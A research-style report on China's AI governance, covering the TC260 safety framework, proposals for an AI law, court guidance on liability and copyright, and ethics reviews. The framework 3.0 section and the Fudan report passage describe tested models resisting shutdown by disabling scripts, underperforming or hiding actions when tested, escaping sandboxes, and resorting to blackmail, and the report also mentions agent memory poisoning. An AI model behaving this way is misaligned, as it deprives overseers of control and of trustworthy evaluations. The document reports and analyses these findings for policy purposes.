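Companies are not legally required to follow the framework. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it is a technical document of the standards committee, not a national standard.

The framework's influence comes from the standards and requirements that officials base on it. Four months after the first version appeared, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards are now in force. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risk. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI risk guide from NIST, the US standards agency, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding requirements much faster.

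They also conclude that the framework is written mainly for Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, not for diplomacy. It has an official English translation and cites China's proposals for global AI governance. But TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where China presented a different AI initiative. The domestic audience makes the passages on weapons and loss of control better evidence of what Chinese officials worry about than they would be in a document written for diplomacy.

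### What changed in version 3.0

TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, six months after the legislature approved the plan. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that the CAC guided the work and that the drafters included its data and technology support centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Inherent and application risks; guidelines for each type of organisation |
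| 2.0 | September 2025 | Derivative risks; five grades of risk; life-cycle guidelines; principles for trustworthy AI |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | Detailed risks from AI agents and robots; a risk management framework for agents; self-improving AI |

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It also says AI shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better ones. The preface recommends watching whether the speed and direction of progress could become impossible for people to predict and control.

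Much of what version 2.0 described as a future possibility appears in version 3.0 as something that has already happened in tests. The drafters cite industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue their task.
- Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
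- Some broke out of a restricted test environment to improve their scores and got into real outside systems.

The framework lists such behaviour as an inherent fault of models, alongside hallucination. This makes a model's resistance to control an engineering problem for its developer to deal with now. The framework also acknowledges that a good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise an assessment and hide its abilities.

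Version 3.0 describes agent risks in four areas: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. For example, an attacker could plant false information in an agent's memory that the agent acts on days later. The section on robots covers injuries, misread sensors, and failures that spread through a group of machines.

The framework calls for research on shared international norms for "catastrophic" AI risks, a word the plan does not use about AI. It also criticises closed models because outsiders find it hard to audit their safety mechanisms, and open models because anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. Life-cycle management therefore has a gap at its last stage, because a developer can retire its own service but not the copies others have downloaded.

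Version 3.0 is no more binding than its predecessor. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products.

In July 2026 the national standards authority approved the drafting of a mandatory standard, Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications, according to the weekly digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Depending on its content, the standard could make some of the framework's advice on agents compulsory. Like the planned standard on grading, it isn't specifically about frontier risk, and it would presumably cover an agent that books train tickets as well as one that can find flaws in a bank's software.

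### Monitoring

Companies do most of the monitoring that the existing rules require, and the CAC and other agencies inspect them.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that version 3.0 would extend this by having companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results, and regulators review some of them and make spot checks. Testers would change the content and setting of the tests as the technology developed.

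Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said China still needs regular, professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails in models. The national standard for generative AI already includes some of these checks for companies to carry out. Wang seems to be complaining that nobody with the right skills does them routinely once a product is running. He also wants better coordination where AI overlaps with data security and the protection of personal information.

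Wang did not mention models that companies use only internally, which the rules on generative AI do not cover. A developer could therefore use such a model to write its next model's code without being monitored, even though the preface to version 3.0 warns about this kind of self-improvement.

### Early warning

A warning system has to collect signs of danger and pass them to people who can act. CNCERT is an obvious candidate to run one for AI, since it already handles computer security emergencies and helped publish version 2.0. Industry bodies could also help. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that such groups can send incident reports and other useful knowledge to security companies and their customers.

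It is less clear what should trigger an AI warning, because officials have no measure comparable to the wind speed forecasters use to issue typhoon alerts. The framework's five grades might serve as one if regulators agreed on how to assign them.

Chinese researchers have also proposed sorting the risks of language models into high, medium and low (贾堃 et al., 2025, *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*). They have AI and human experts break real incidents down into standard "risk label cards", then score the risks with a modified version of DREAD. DREAD, a software security method, rates a threat by its damage, how easily an attacker can repeat and exploit it, how many users it affects and how easy it is to discover. It suits cases where a hacker tricks a chatbot, but is an awkward fit for a model that misbehaves without an attacker, because two of its five criteria concern how an attacker would find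 and use the flaw.

Alerts for loss of control are especially hard to define. *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It identifies two elements: the system stops following rules or human wishes, and people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An agent can meet the first condition without the second, for example if it ignores one command but shuts down when someone cuts the power. Without an established definition, one company might report this as a serious incident while another fixes it as a bug.

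A warning could also come too late even if everyone agreed on the terms. 姚旭 and colleagues (2026) argue in the Fudan University report *全球人工智能治理趋势* that nobody has a reliable test for when AI becomes generally capable. Regulators who wait for proof may miss their chance to act, but acting early may needlessly hold back useful technology.

### Emergency response

Providers' existing duties to stop and report problems mainly cover illegal output, so they work for emergencies such as a chatbot spreading a false rumour about a flood. They would be of little use if an AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, because the hospital would need help from several agencies, which the chatbot rules do not organise.

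#### Miao Wei's proposal

The most concrete proposal for filling this gap came from Miao Wei, a former head of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology who now sits on the standing committee of the national advisory body. According to aisafetychina's summary of his article in the *People's Daily* during the March 2026 meetings, he called for an emergency management mechanism for AI that would involve many government departments and hold regular drills. He also proposed regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI products under supervision and relaxed rules, and cooperation with other countries on cybercrime.

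Drills would help because responsibility for AI is divided among several bodies. In a rehearsal of an attack on the power grid, the CAC, the police, the industry ministry and the grid company would find out whether each expected another to order a model disconnected. The plan does not mention drills, and Miao's proposal is advice from a respected former minister that no agency has to follow.

#### The Emergency Response Law

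On 6 November 2026, the NPCSC amended the Emergency Response Law, China's general law on handling disasters, accidents and other emergencies. There is little evidence that this amendment provides the legal basis for what the plan promises. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the law as one of 15 amended by a single decision, and mentions AI only in connection with a separate vote, on the agreement to set up WAICO. Lawmakers often use such decisions to bring several laws into line with each other, so the amendment should not count as progress on AI emergencies unless its text covers them.

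#### Warnings from security companies

Several delegates at the March meetings described the emergencies they had in mind. Qi Xiangdong warned about AI escaping human control, and Zhou Hongyi warned about "hacker agents". Zong Qiang of China Telecom, according to aisafetychina, said AI-written malicious code and live voice imitation were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100 percent. That can't be true of fraud in general, since most people who get a scam call do not pay, but it might be true of a few carefully prepared attacks.

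Qi was also worried about robots and other machines that AI controls. He said their security problems "are only just emerging" and would undoubtedly become very serious, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility*. Version 3.0 of the framework, released six months later, has a section on this subject.

All three men recommended using AI for cyber defence, and Zong also wanted a dedicated law. Qi and Zhou have a business interest in AI cyber defence, but independent sources, including scientists with no security products to sell, also support the men's account of the threat.

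### Chinese work on frontier risk

In April 2026, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other foreign researchers in London for the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of national governments' attack methods within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

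In February 2026, Tsinghua's security centre, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation group, discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs. The Tsinghua centre's report on the subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), has chapters on domestic controls and on whether China and the United States could limit the danger together.

翁春露 (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, takes a more drastic view, arguing that Chinese research treats AI too much like an ordinary social risk. Weng, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster. He recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems that tolerate failure, all drawn from the engineering of dangerous industrial plants. A student's article does not represent Party policy, but it shows that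 researchers at a Party institution can discuss AI in these terms.

#### Evidence from foreign models

The Fudan report supports its concern about deception with test results from American models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened with shutdown, resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs, using fictional personal details about an engineer. In another, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 percent of runs. The report also cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in its first month.

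These tests show that the behaviour is possible, but they put models in artificial situations, so the percentages do not measure how often it would occur in normal use. Relying on them also leaves Chinese regulators knowing more about the weaknesses of foreign models than about those of the models on their own register. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States.

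#### Voluntary commitments

Companies have also made safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published a set in December 2024, and a broader version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, presented the framework jointly with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others.

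IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reported that the new version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. CAICT said it would work with signatories to disclose what they had done and to test and verify it. Disclosure and testing matter most because a promise to prevent frontier risks means little if nobody can check whether a company has measured them. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that skipped the checks would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty.

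### Preparation for severe risk, or ordinary cybersecurity?

The plan's clause on life-cycle risk could plausibly be either China's first step towards preparing for AI disasters or an extension of routine cybersecurity to a new kind of software.

The institutions involved support the cybersecurity reading. A cybersecurity committee writes the framework, the computer emergency centre helped to publish version 2.0, and the launch takes place each year during National Cybersecurity Week. Monitoring, warning and response are also routine work for teams that defend computer networks. None of the plan's examples of harm, such as deepfakes, is catastrophic. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect it to lose its priority.

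The framework's long list of risks can mislead readers who take "AI safety" in the narrow sense. Version 3.0 includes foreign export controls among the inherent risks of AI because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The term *anquan* is broad enough to cover both trade restrictions and a model that resists shutdown, so the two can appear in the same chapter.

The evidence for the other reading comes from what Chinese leaders and experts have added since 2025. Xi called the risks unprecedented and has insisted on human control. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who helped explain version 2.0 to Chinese readers, considered its discussion of extreme risks among the most important changes. A year later, version 3.0 discussed catastrophe, self-improvement and models that deceive their testers, none of which a guide to network security would need to cover.

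Ordinary cybersecurity may not be enough to manage AI risk. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT says that AI's risks take more complex forms than those of traditional network and data security, that testing is harder, and that existing management methods do not fit well. For example, a security team can usually patch a known software flaw, but it has no equivalent fix for a model that has learned to behave well only when someone is watching.

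The two readings overlap most in cyberattacks. Version 3.0 describes an agent that is given a legitimate task but breaks the rules, decides by itself to attack a computer system and causes a large incident without warning. This would be both a cybersecurity emergency and a loss of control. Officials who prepare for it will build some of the capacity they would need in worse cases, including knowing whom to call and how to disconnect a model.

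On balance, the cybersecurity reading fits the plan's clause better at present, because it matches existing bodies and procedures. The expert guidance is moving toward the severe-risk reading, which would become the better one if regulators required developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before using them internally, or set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. Either requirement could first appear in the coming mandatory standard on agents, although a standard for applications may not cover models that a company has not yet put into a product.

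## Will China pass a comprehensive AI law?

China will probably pass a general AI law, but the government has not published a draft or set a date. In early November 2026 the country still had no national law devoted to AI. Its rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI are only departmental rules. The five-year plan contains no commitment to a general AI law, but officials have called for "comprehensive" legislation since May 2026.

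### The bill that disappeared

In 2023, the State Council announced that it would work toward an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to send to the NPCSC. Bills in that category have no deadline, and the government published no text. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and referred only to legislation on AI's "healthy development", which could mean one law or several.

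The legislature amended an existing law instead. A new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates its first paragraph, under which the state:

- supports research on AI theory and on key technologies such as algorithms
- builds up training data and computing power
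- improves ethical norms for AI
- strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and security supervision
- promotes the use and sound development of AI

A second paragraph supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. The article gives companies no new duties and sets no penalties. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor whose newspaper piece Cowhig translated, says the article writes into statute the principle of giving development and security equal weight, which lower-ranking rules had already adopted. A ministry that issues a rule on AI risk monitoring can now cite a law that mentions the subject.

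In March 2026, at the session that approved the five-year plan, officials were still cautious about an AI law. Zhao Leji, who chairs the NPCSC, told delegates in his *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026) that it would "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". The same report makes a firmer promise to "formulate" laws on finance, childcare services and cross-border corruption. The justice minister, He Rong, likewise promised faster research on AI legislation, but neither official mentioned a draft or a date.

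### Stronger wording since May 2026

The State Council and the NPCSC published their legislative plans for the year on 11 May. In the preface to its plan, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. It also promised better laws on important uses of AI and on what AI depends on, such as data, computing power, algorithms and intellectual property.

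The lists that follow the preface do not include an AI bill. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council planned to submit 14 draft laws to the NPCSC, each with a named drafting body, and was preparing 28 more. An AI bill could fall only under a final catch-all category, which includes projects urgently needed to develop "new productive forces". The State Council made a stronger promise in the 2026 plan than in its 2023 and 2024 plans, but only the earlier plans listed the bill by name.

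The NPCSC's own plan lists AI among the projects on which "relevant parties" should press ahead with research and drafting. The NPCSC will consider a bill "as circumstances warrant", according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). The plan goes further than Zhao's report two months earlier by mentioning drafting, but it also sets no date. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), an official English summary of both plans, mentions road traffic, teachers and childcare but not AI.

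On 31 July an NDRC spokesperson said the government would speed up work on an "AI law", according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The Politburo had called for a better AI governance system the day before.

The latest promise came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said the government would review what it had learned from governing AI and accelerate "basic, comprehensive" legislation, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. He described the aim as building the main beams and pillars of a legal system for AI. He said more specific laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications would proceed alongside it. Wang gave no text or timetable.

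"Basic" and "comprehensive" suggest a framework law that sets general principles and divides responsibilities, with later rules filling in the details. Such a law could be short and leave ministries to set the difficult thresholds. The NDRC, which leads on AI Plus, has made the two most recent promises. No public document names the drafting body, but if the NDRC also leads the drafting, the bill may give more weight to promoting the industry than one from the CAC would.

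The NPCSC normally considers a bill three times, usually with months between readings. Even a bill that the State Council submitted early in 2027 would have to move fairly quickly to pass before the end of that year. The current legislature's term ends in March 2028, after which a new NPCSC will draw up its own five-year list of bills. The first firm sign of progress would be an AI bill listed by name in the State Council's 2027 legislative plan, with a drafting body assigned.

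### What the scholars' drafts propose

Chinese legal scholars have published several complete drafts of a comprehensive AI law. None has official status, but the scholars often advise the government, and their drafts show which designs are under discussion.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, wrote the earliest draft. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation of it. The draft covers the development, provision and use of AI, so it would apply to a model before launch, unlike the current rules on generative AI services. Its main tool is a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI. A company would need a permit to develop or provide anything on the list, but would only have to file details of other systems.

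Experts at 20 academies and universities and one company released version 2.0 in April 2024. This version again combines a negative list with record-keeping, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). It also exempts people who publish free open-source components from liability if they clearly explain the components' functions and risks.

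In March 2024, a group that included Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law released a rival draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. The draft covers both the public and private sectors and pays special attention to "critical AI", according to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The draft also specifies when developers, providers or users are liable for misuse. It would allow training on copyrighted works in most cases and protect content that people create with AI's help.

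With a negative list, a company that makes a homework tutor can check whether tutors are listed and, if not, file its details and launch. This makes the rules predictable, but officials have to anticipate each dangerous use. A category such as "critical AI" can cover a new product without being updated, but companies near the boundary may not know which duties they have.

In October 2026 four institutes, including Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School, published another expert draft. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces it with three questions:

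- May a company train a model on an illustrator's work without permission?
- How far is a provider responsible when its language model gives a wrong answer?
- How can the victim of a face-swapped video collect evidence and defend their rights?

Scholars interviewed by Caixin said the draft gives users specific rights and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate requirements, the number of procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. This changes the case for a general law, which people often expect to add duties. A single statute might instead reduce the work of a company that now registers an algorithm, files a model and submits overlapping safety documents.

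### One law, or one sector at a time?

By 2024, support for an AI law had become the mainstream view among Chinese academics, though they still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules, according to the editors' introduction to a symposium by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法*.

Wang Yi, a legal scholar at CASS, argues for a dedicated AI law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026). Wang says China's AI provisions are scattered across different laws with no common purpose, so some problems have no rule and others have several. Wang also thinks lawmakers are stuck trying to balance efficiency, safety and innovation, and that a law aimed at trustworthiness could serve all three, because people use a technology more readily when they know their rights and who is responsible for mistakes.

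Zhi Zhenfeng, also at CASS, prefers to start with narrower rules. He told Legal Daily that industries differ too much for one law to regulate them precisely, and that a law that tries to cover everything may end up as a set of empty principles. Zhi would wait for a general law until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well existing regulation works. In the meantime, they can learn from court cases and local laws.

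Some of the local experience Zhi wants is coming from Xiamen and Hangzhou, which both published draft AI regulations for comment in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree. Both drafts mainly promote the industry, but Xiamen's has a chapter on safety governance, and Hangzhou's calls for risk assessment and emergency response.

Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, takes a position between the two. He wants the law to set a top-level framework that specifies which values everyone in the industry must consider, who decides what, and by which procedure. This is close to what the NDRC seems to mean by "basic" legislation.

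Another objection is to organising a law around a list of risks. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues that such a law would treat AI as uniform and base its rules on anxiety. It recommends matching regulation to a system's capabilities, its ability to judge and its task. This is a stronger objection to a simple negative list than to the framework Dai proposes.

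Wang Yi and Zhi disagree less than they first appear to, because Zhi accepts that a general law should come eventually. He also wants to raise the plan's three procedures (algorithm registration, transparency management and security assessment) from departmental rules to a higher legal level within three to five years. Moving all three into a statute would achieve much of what supporters of a general law want.

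The argument for waiting is strongest for technical requirements, which could soon be out of date if they were written into a statute. It is weaker for liability and copyright, because ministries cannot settle those questions by themselves and judges are left to decide them until a law passes.

### The Supreme People's Court steps in

The plan's clause on ownership and responsibility only calls for exploring rules. Six months later, on 7 September 2026, China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance, the *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), usually called the Opinions. The introduction cites that clause and notes that China has no dedicated AI law. The Opinions therefore explain how judges should apply existing laws, such as the Civil Code and the Copyright Law.

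Article 3 makes fault the normal basis for liability. A person harmed by AI must usually show that someone acted wrongly, unless another law sets a stricter test. Judges should consider how the system was used, how independently it operated, how transparent it was, and what the developer or provider did, or could have done, to prevent harm. When assessing a user's liability, judges should consider how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

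| Situation | How the Opinions assign liability |
|---|---|
| A chatbot produces a defamatory statement by itself | The provider is liable if it receives a proper notice and does not act promptly |
| A user deliberately prompts a system to defame someone | The user is liable, and the provider may be too if it ignores a notice |
| AI output infringes copyright | Judges divide liability by each party's control, duty of care, role and profit |
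| A user knows of an existing work and generates a very similar one | The user infringes, unless an exception such as fair use applies |
| Someone publishes free open-source code modules and discloses their functions and risks | Judges may find the publisher not liable |
| A car with assisted driving crashes | The driver, maker and seller may share liability |

The court adapted the "safe harbour" rule for online platforms to chatbots. Under that rule, a platform escapes liability if it removes harmful material after a complaint. The rule fits chatbots imperfectly because a model may repeat a false statement in different words, which a provider can't prevent by deleting a single post. The Opinions require "necessary measures", such as stopping the infringing output or blocking certain instructions, so a provider may have to keep checking that its fix works.

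The safe harbour also has a limit, since a provider that ignores an obvious violation could be liable under Article 1197 of the Civil Code even without notice. According to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), the court's judicial committee insisted on this point and said companies may not take the profit without accepting the responsibility.

Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether rules would hold back the industry. He defends the fault test because, under it, a careful company will not be liable for every error. On open source, he points out that people who give code away cannot control what others build with it. But the exemption refers to "code modules" and may not cover someone who publishes a complete model. For open-source releases more generally, judges are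 to consider the licence, the safety measures and how much the publisher disclosed, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026).

#### A chatbot that promised compensation

China's first lawsuit over an AI hallucination shows how the fault test works. A user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot responded that the information was correct and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan.

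The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim. It reasoned that a chatbot is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise for its company. It also found the company not at fault, because it had warned users that answers could be wrong and had taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

In another case, however, a court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges, according to People's Court Daily. Both rulings fit a fault test, since a false accusation can do more damage than a mistake about a campus, and a company that learns of such an accusation has a clear reason to stop it.

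The test is harder on victims when several parties are involved. If a hospital's adapted model misses a tumour, for example, the patient may not know who made the mistake. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), suggests asking who controls the technology, who profits from it and who could foresee the harm. In this example, the developer, the hospital and the doctor could each be the answer to a different question.

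### Who owns what AI produces?

The Opinions do not settle whether AI-generated material can be copyrighted. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told China Youth Daily that views differed widely during drafting (*最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, 2026). The court will address the question through example cases and answers to judges' questions until a consensus forms.

In practice, judges look for a person's creative contribution. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled against a blogger who had used a picture without permission. A man surnamed Li had made the picture with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The court found that Li's choice of prompts and settings, and his repeated adjustments, reflected his own aesthetic judgement. It treated the picture as his work and awarded him 500 yuan. The developer of the image generator did not own the picture, because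 it had made only the tool.

By 2026 the main difficulty had become proving how a work was made. According to the June issue of Merits & Tree's newsletter, the Guangzhou Internet Court held that an AI illustration was not a "work" because there was too little evidence of how its maker had created it. An illustrator who wants protection should therefore keep prompts, drafts and records of changes. Someone who types a one-line prompt and accepts the first result probably has little evidence to offer.

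This approach makes ownership depend on effort that a court can see, and it leaves much material without an owner. If a company generates 10,000 product pictures automatically, a competitor may be free to copy them, although unfair competition rules could still apply.

The Opinions are clearer about inventions. A person who uses AI can be the inventor under patent law if they made a creative contribution to the invention's essential features. The State Council's separate five-year plan for intellectual property calls for better rules on AI outputs, according to the court's introduction to the Opinions.

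### May developers train on copyrighted work?

The other question the court left open affects almost all large models, because developers train them on huge collections of text and images that include copyrighted works. The Copyright Law has no specific provision on AI training. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to respect intellectual property, but they are a departmental rule. Zeng told Procuratorate Daily that judges can use the measures to decide how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for finding that it infringed copyright. Some Chinese publishers now print a ban on AI training on the copyright page of their books.

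The Opinions do help a copyright owner who sues over a model's output. The owner must first provide basic evidence that the AI generated the disputed content and that it closely resembles the original. A developer that denies infringement must then present evidence about the sources of its training data, the training process and how the model works. Li explained that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence. Regulators keep what they learn through the current filing system confidential, so the rule could make training practices more visible, but only when someone sues.

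The rule is less useful against a company that uses somebody else's model. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a case about a website whose AI drawing tool, which used another company's model, produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court found the website liable, partly because it had no complaints channel and did not warn users about infringement, and awarded 10,000 yuan. But it refused to order the website to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the website had not trained the model. The rights holder would have had to pursue the developer separately.

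The rules on personal data are clearer. Under Article 6 of the Opinions, a developer may generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has clearly refused. The developer needs consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights. Procuratorate Daily describes a 2025 case in which police penalised a training-data company for handling facial data without first assessing the effect on privacy.

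Voices also have strong protection. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in April 2024 that using AI to recreate someone's recognisable voice without consent can infringe their rights, Newsgd reported. The Opinions apply the same principle to anyone who trains AI on a person's voice to imitate it. A voice actor can therefore object to an AI copy with more confidence than an illustrator whose pictures were used to train an image model.

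The scholars Zhang and Yang offer one possible solution in their drafts, which would allow most training on copyrighted works. This would suit AI developers, who could not realistically negotiate with every author, but writers and artists would lose a source of income unless the law also required payment.

China may not need an AI law to create a copyright exception for AI training. The Copyright Law also permits uses set out in other laws or administrative regulations, so the State Council could add AI training by regulation. The council's 2026 legislative plan lists the Copyright Law's implementing regulations among those it is preparing to amend, according to China IP Law Update. That entry does not mention AI, but the amendment could settle the question sooner than a comprehensive law.

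## What do the plan's ethics provisions ask of developers?

The plan calls for officials to improve AI ethics guidelines but doesn't contain any, so developers have to look at separate ministry documents. China published general principles in 2021, a system of ethics reviews for science in 2023, and a version of that system for AI in spring 2026. Stricter rules for AI companions took effect in July 2026.

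### From principles to reviews

In September 2021, the Ministry of Science and Technology published *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), a set of ethical norms for AI. Its principles cover human well-being, fairness, privacy, human control, responsibility and knowledge of ethics. Under the principle of control, people have the right to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time and stop a system from running. The norms set no penalties, so a company that made its chatbot hard to leave would violate them without breaking a binding rule.

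In September 2023, ten bodies, including the science ministry and the military's science and technology commission, added a procedure for ethics reviews. Under the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (English translation by CSET, 2025), institutions review their own projects, and outside experts check the riskiest ones.

A draft for AI followed in August 2025. The final version, the Measures for the Ethical Review and Services of AI Science and Technology (Trial), took effect on the day of issue, but sources disagree on the date. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives 20 March, while *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by the Han Kun lawyers 段志超, 王雨婷, 洪丹敏 and colleagues, gives 2 April. The industry ministry announced the measures on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance*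 (2026). The ten departments probably signed them in March and published them in April.

The departments issued the measures as a notice, which ranks below a departmental rule and in China cannot create new administrative penalties. Article 32 therefore contains no fines and refers officials to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. To punish a company for skipping a review, officials have to find a suitable penalty in one of those laws.

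In practice, the system is still at the trial stage. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 in provincial-level regions that have national AI pilot zones. In late August the ministry was still organising trials in several cities, according to 新京报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026).

### How an ethics review works

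Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the measures that would apply, for example, to a start-up planning a companion app whose characters remember a user's conversations for months.

Article 2 covers AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The app is probably covered because it could affect users' mental health. Article 2 doesn't require a public launch, so a model used only by a company's own engineers could also need a review, even though the rules on generative AI services would not cover it. But the developer has to recognise that its project is risky, and the measures include no test for this.

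The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee. The application describes the algorithm, the sources of data, the funding, the planned tests and the expected users. It also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. A company without a suitable committee can use one of the service centres that local authorities and ministries may set up.

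The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The 2023 measures, which still govern the committee's make-up, require at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a full review meeting.

The committee examines six subjects. For the companion app, they might lead to questions like these:

- **Well-being:** Do the benefits to lonely users justify the risk that some will withdraw from other people?
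- **Fairness:** Did the company choose its training data reasonably and take steps against discrimination?
- **Control:** Can users correct or stop a character, and does the company have a plan for emergencies?
- **Transparency:** Do users know how the character works and what could go wrong?
- **Accountability:** Do the logs contain enough detail to trace a harmful answer to its cause?
- **Privacy:** How does the company protect months of intimate conversation?

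段 and colleagues expect well-being and control to matter most for emotional AI, because its main dangers are psychological harm and manipulation. They advise companies to consider both while designing a product, not just before launch.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | At least five committee members | 30 days |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes to an approved plan, or routine follow-up | At least two members | 30 days |
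| Emergency | Urgent situations such as public emergencies | The committee or service centre | 72 hours |
| Expert re-examination | Projects on the high-risk list | A panel that the authorities organise, after the first review | A further 30 days |

The committee can approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it, and must explain a refusal. The applicant then has three working days to appeal to the same committee or service centre, which makes a new decision within seven working days if the grounds are good enough. The measures don't provide for an appeal to anyone else or specify what happens to a project after a failed appeal. The start-up could presumably redesign the app and apply again.

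After approving a project, the committee normally checks it at least once a year and can suspend or end it if the risks change.

### When outside experts re-examine a project

Outside experts must look again at three kinds of development:

1. Human–machine integration systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions, or life and health.
2. Models, apps and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise people or guide social consciousness.
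3. Highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

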